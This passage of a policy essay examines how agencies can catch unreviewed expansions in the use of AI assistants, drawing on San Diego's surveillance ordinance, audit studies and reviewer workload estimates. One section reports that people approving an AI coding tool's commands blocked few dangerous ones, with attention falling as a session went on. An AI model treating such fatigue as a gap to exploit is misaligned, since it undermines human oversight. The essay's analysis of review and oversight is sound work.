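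The readers and the cameras came under a single contract worth nearly $12 million, and Balc (2026), in *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*, reports that the city could not separate them. The council therefore voted on the cameras too, and rejected their use policy five to two. A reviewer at the benefits agency could face the same problem if refusing the fraud ranking meant giving up the letters.

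### Where technical limits leak

Technical limits stop two changes that most other designs miss or detect late. The assistant cannot summarise case files it cannot open, although a clerk could still paste in a page by hand. It also cannot close a claim without write access to the claims database.

The fraud ranking is harder to block because it may need no more data than the letters do. An assistant that can read claims to write about them can also rank them by suspicion. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains this with a distinction from the philosophy of technology between technical and social functions. A chatbot's technical function, generating text from prompts, stays fixed while its social function changes from, say, a therapist to a reviewer of scientific papers. The paper concludes that a regulator who specifies only the technical function will not manage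 the effects of a system's use. Limiting the assistant to opening one claim at a time might help a little, because ranking 5,000 claims would be tedious.

The limits also fail to catch the housing department, which sets up its own copy of the assistant with its own settings.

A limit can also have a deliberate gap. San Diego police officers had to give a reason for each search of the licence-plate system, but one of the choices in the software was "other". The department removed that option only in October 2026, according to *San Diego police will no longer use "other" as reason for searching* (Hargrove and Balc, 2026). The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) suggests a firmer control, which is software that will not proceed without a traceable incident number. That would stop idle searches, though an officer could still enter the number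 of an unrelated case.

Limits take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an AI coding tool from the rest of a computer as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. For the benefits agency, some of that work would be useful, because somebody could ask why each time a team wanted the IT office to open another set of records.

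### When the purpose stays the same

A trigger based on use misses the new model, because the system is still used to draft letters. It could also miss a slower change that research on function creep has mostly ignored. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) points out that a system can keep its official role while shifting towards one side of it.

Suppose the agency gets its ranking approved for "finding incorrect payments". In the first year, the ranking finds underpaid and overpaid claimants in equal numbers. Staff then adjust it to find more overpayments, because recovering them saves money, and by the third year it finds almost nothing else. The approved purpose would still describe the system accurately, so no one would have a new use to declare.

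*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes triggers that could catch some of this. It suggests asking whether an update substantially changes the rate at which an agency approves benefit claims, the factors behind the system's output, or the system's basic structure. The first test is useful because agencies already count approvals and refusals, so nobody has to declare anything. If refusals rose from 12% to 16% in the month after an agency adopted a new model, a reviewer would have a reason to investigate.

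But the reviewer would have to rule out other causes, such as a change in the law. The assistant could also do harm without changing the rate, for example by giving refused claimants the wrong appeal deadline.

### Four steps from a change to a refusal

Under any design, four things must happen for a review to stop a bad change. Someone must declare or observe the change, a rule (the trigger) must class it as needing review, a competent reviewer must look at it, and that reviewer must be able to stop it. The chance that all four happen is the product of each step's chance, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The percentages below are invented.

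| Situation | Declared or observed | Trigger fires | Competent reviewer looks | Reviewer can stop it | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step is strong | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| Staff seldom declare new uses | 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 15% |
| Same, but the other steps are perfect | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| The agency gets notice but has almost no power to refuse | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 7% |

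Even with four strong steps, about a third of bad changes get through. If staff declare only one new use in five, the agency would catch only 20% even if every other step were perfect. Hiring better reviewers would help very little until more new uses reached them.

Surveys suggest that declaration is often the weak step. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI for work, and 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their organisation's policies. Others may not know a policy exists. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public sector staff in four regions, only 8% of the British respondents had heard of the UK government's framework for generative AI, a little over a year after its publication. Both surveys asked about AI in general, so they don't show how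 often staff declare a new use of an approved tool.

The last step can work quickly when the reviewer has real power. By noon on the day after San Diego's vote, every police officer had lost access to the licence-plate readers except two administrators shutting the system down, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a republished San Diego Union-Tribune article. FedRAMP had the formal power to refuse GCC High but did not use it because so many agencies already depended on the product.

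### The chance that an audit finds something

A random audit can find expansions that nobody has declared. If auditors draw each item with probability s, and n of the items are unreviewed expansions, the chance of drawing at least one expansion is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If they sample one item in ten and there are twelve such expansions in a year, that chance is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

On average, the auditors would draw only 1.2 of the twelve expansions, so about eleven would continue unexamined. The chance of catching any particular one, such as the fraud ranking, is 10%. This kind of audit is a good way to show that an agency has a problem, but it would miss most instances of it.

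The 72% also depends on auditors recognising every expansion they draw, and on every expansion being among the items they sample from. If they miss half of those they draw, the effective rate falls to 5%, and the chance of finding at least one drops to 46%. If they sample orders, and only four of the twelve expansions involved an order, the chance is about 34%. Sampling records of what staff do with the assistant would avoid this problem but would reduce privacy.

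An audit catches an expansion only after it has begun. If auditors visit each December, a ranking that started in February will have affected claimants for ten months.

Audits may also deter people from skipping review. *Audit risk and rent extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) reports a randomised experiment in Brazilian local government. Raising the yearly risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points reduced the share of procurement processes with evidence of corruption by about 15 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on the quality of public health services. This evidence applies better to avoidance, such as an official hiding a fraud model, than to drift, where a clerk does not know that a new use needs review and so has no reason to fear an audit.

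Audits can also distort officials' choices. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that audits in Chile led public bodies to use fewer auctions and reduced competition among suppliers. Auditors made more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a comparable direct contract and found twice as many infractions, so an official could expect a cleaner report by choosing the direct contract, which was the simpler procedure.

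AI audits could have the same effect. Auditors can criticise dozens of answers in a long impact assessment but have none to criticise when a team never declared its system. They could reduce this effect by treating a missing assessment as much more serious than a flawed one.

### Two thousand orders a year

Suppose a government department places 2,000 orders a year that might involve AI, and a proper review takes ten hours. Reviewing them all would take 20,000 hours, or 12.5 reviewers working 1,600 hours a year each. With only four reviewers, the department can finish 640 reviews in the first year, leaving 1,360 orders still waiting.

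It could sort the orders first:

| Task | Orders | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short screening of every order | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Full review of the riskiest 5% | 100 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Random audit of one in ten of the rest | 190 | 4 | 760 |
| Total | | | 5,760 |

Four reviewers could do this, and each risky order would get a full week of attention. If they spread the same 5,760 hours evenly, every order would get less than three. (FedRAMP's staff spent 480 hours on GCC High alone.)

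The outcome then depends on the screening. If it wrongly passes 20 risky orders, the random audit will draw two of them on average and has about an 88% chance of drawing at least one. The department would probably learn that its screening had failed, but it would still have to find the other orders.

This count includes only orders. If 500 clerks each tried one new task a month with an assistant they already had, that would add 6,000 new uses a year, three times the number of orders. A department is unlikely to spend ten hours reviewing each one.

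### San Diego's backlog

Before San Diego's council adopted its surveillance ordinance in 2022, the city's Office of the Independent Budget Analyst estimated what it would cost to review nearly everything. Its report, *Fiscal Impacts Associated with Proposed Surveillance Ordinance* (2022), used a preliminary list of about 400 technologies. The office expected most departments to absorb the work, but thought the police and the city attorney might each want one or two more staff, at $100,000 to $150,000 per position. It also suggested letting the council exempt harmless tools such as Zoom from yearly reports.

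The work turned out to be much harder to handle. Each technology needed two reports, a community meeting in every council district where the city would use it, a review by a volunteer board and a council vote. Governing magazine reported that holding separate meetings for all of the police department's tools would have meant more than 600 meetings. After about a year, only one of more than 300 technologies had completed the process, according to Government Technology. Officials warned that contracts could lapse because the city could not renew them without a review.

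The council extended the deadline by three years, to September 2026. StateScoop reported that the city would have to review seven or eight technologies a month to meet it. In July 2024, KPBS (2024) found that few departments had sent the board anything.

The council had already narrowed the law in January 2024. KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024) reports that the list of technologies had included Google Maps and email newsletter software, so the mayor's complaint about the law's breadth was plausible. But the amendments went beyond such tools, and one exempted software that police use to analyse data the city has already approved or exempted. Council President Sean Elo-Rivera objected that "software that supercharges the technology that has been approved is super concerning".

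A new analysis of approved data is a typical scope expansion, like the benefits agency's ranking of claims it already held. If the law had required less paperwork for harmless tools, this kind of change might have stayed under review. San Diego's experience does not prove that, because the police might have sought the exemption anyway.

### Approval as a habit

Reviewers can also keep up with a heavy load by hardly reading what they review. The best figures on this come from other fields. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, 2025) examines how judges review applications for search warrants. Judges eventually approved 98% of them. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, read and approved one warrant in ten within sixty seconds. The study suggests that judges did not read many of the warrants carefully or in full. KSL NewsRadio (2026), which puts the sample at more than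 33,000 warrants, reports that members of Utah's judiciary dispute the conclusions. The high approval rate might partly mean that police know what judges require, but that would not explain how a judge could read a long application in a minute.

Similar figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. The technology site Hyrax reports a more informative test, in which people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while an automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

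Anthropic published its figures to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with a classifier, so it had an interest in the result. A programmer who clicks through 50 requests in an afternoon is also in a different position from an official who reads ten orders a week. But the decline within a session is a reason for caution about any design that sends reviewers a long run of mostly harmless cases.

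Hyrax reports that users of the same tool rejected 39% of whole plans. Some rejections were surely about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people think harder when they have one substantial thing to judge. For the benefits agency, this favours a single review of "using the assistant on case files" over a permission request each time a clerk opens a file.

### Staff who go elsewhere

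If approval is slow, staff may open a free chatbot at home or on their phones. Many already use tools their employer did not supply. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, 65% of European respondents used generative AI, while 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. In the global study cited in *Detecting Shadow AI*, 70% of employees who used AI at work relied on free public tools and 42% on tools from their employer.

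It is less clear that strict review causes this. Neither survey compares strict organisations with relaxed ones, and staff may use public tools because their employer has bought nothing, or because the free ones are better. The strict rule can also be a response to unsafe use, as when Samsung banned generative AI in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Still, an agency that takes four months to approve case summaries should expect some clerks not to wait, and those clerks will be sending medical reports to a company the agency has no contract with. A small trial without medical files, run while the review continues, would give clerks less reason to use public tools.

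### Designs that cover each other's gaps

Combining two review designs helps most when they draw on different sources of information about changes. Advance notice comes from the supplier, which knows about new models and features but not about what clerks do. A trigger based on use relies on staff, who know how they use the system but may never hear that the model has changed. Together the two designs cover all five changes, though the fraud ranking is caught only if someone declares it.

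Adding technical limits makes declaration less voluntary. If the IT office will open case files to the assistant only after a use review, a team that wants summaries of those files has to request one. Suppose, in the invented figures above, that staff declare 20% of new uses and these limits reveal 40% of the others. The agency would then know about 52% of new uses, and the chance that all four steps succeed would rise from 15% to about 38%. Checking a random sample of how staff use the assistant could find some of the rest, including rankings that need no new access. A review when the approval expires catches the remaining uses, provided that the reviewer asks what the assistant does now and compares it with the first approval.

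*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns a proposed identity system for AI agents in China, recommends a similar mix. It argues that technical limits on tracing an agent's owner are necessary but not enough to prevent function creep. It also recommends an independent body with real enforcement power, periodic reviews after which permission lapses, and public statistics on how often officials trace owners. The paper is a proposal and reports no results from combining these designs.

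San Diego's ordinance is the closest to a working example. A new purpose or location needs a council vote, regardless of the technology's cost. Departments must also list each year the upgrades and settings changes that expanded what a technology can do, including the supplier's. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board tells departments that don't know of any changes to ask the supplier, and says that leaving maintenance to the supplier without watching for changes "is no longer acceptable practice".

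Under the ordinance, staff can take their proposal straight to the council if the board does nothing for 90 days, so a volunteer board cannot block departments by failing to act. The city must also stop using an existing technology if the council has not approved it within four meetings of first considering it, so a department cannot keep a technology just because the council has not decided.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of such a mix than for others.

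| Part | What supports it | What remains reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice, with tests agreed beforehand | Regulators already use agreed tests for medical devices | That agencies can write good tests for a general assistant |
| Trigger based on use | San Diego's council has voted on new uses in public | That office staff would declare theirs |
| Access opened only after a use review | GAO's finding that unprompted contracting staff often skip approval | That a blocked file would prompt a review, and not a workaround |
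| Random audit | An experiment in Brazil on corruption in procurement | That it would deter or find unreviewed uses of AI |
| Expiry date | San Diego ended a programme at a yearly review | That a reviewer would notice a change without help from the press |

San Diego also shows that a combination of review designs depends heavily on its weakest part. The ordinance required a vote on any new purpose, but the alleged tracking of an officer and a domestic violence victim took place inside a system the council had already approved. Until the month before, its software had let police give "other" as their reason.
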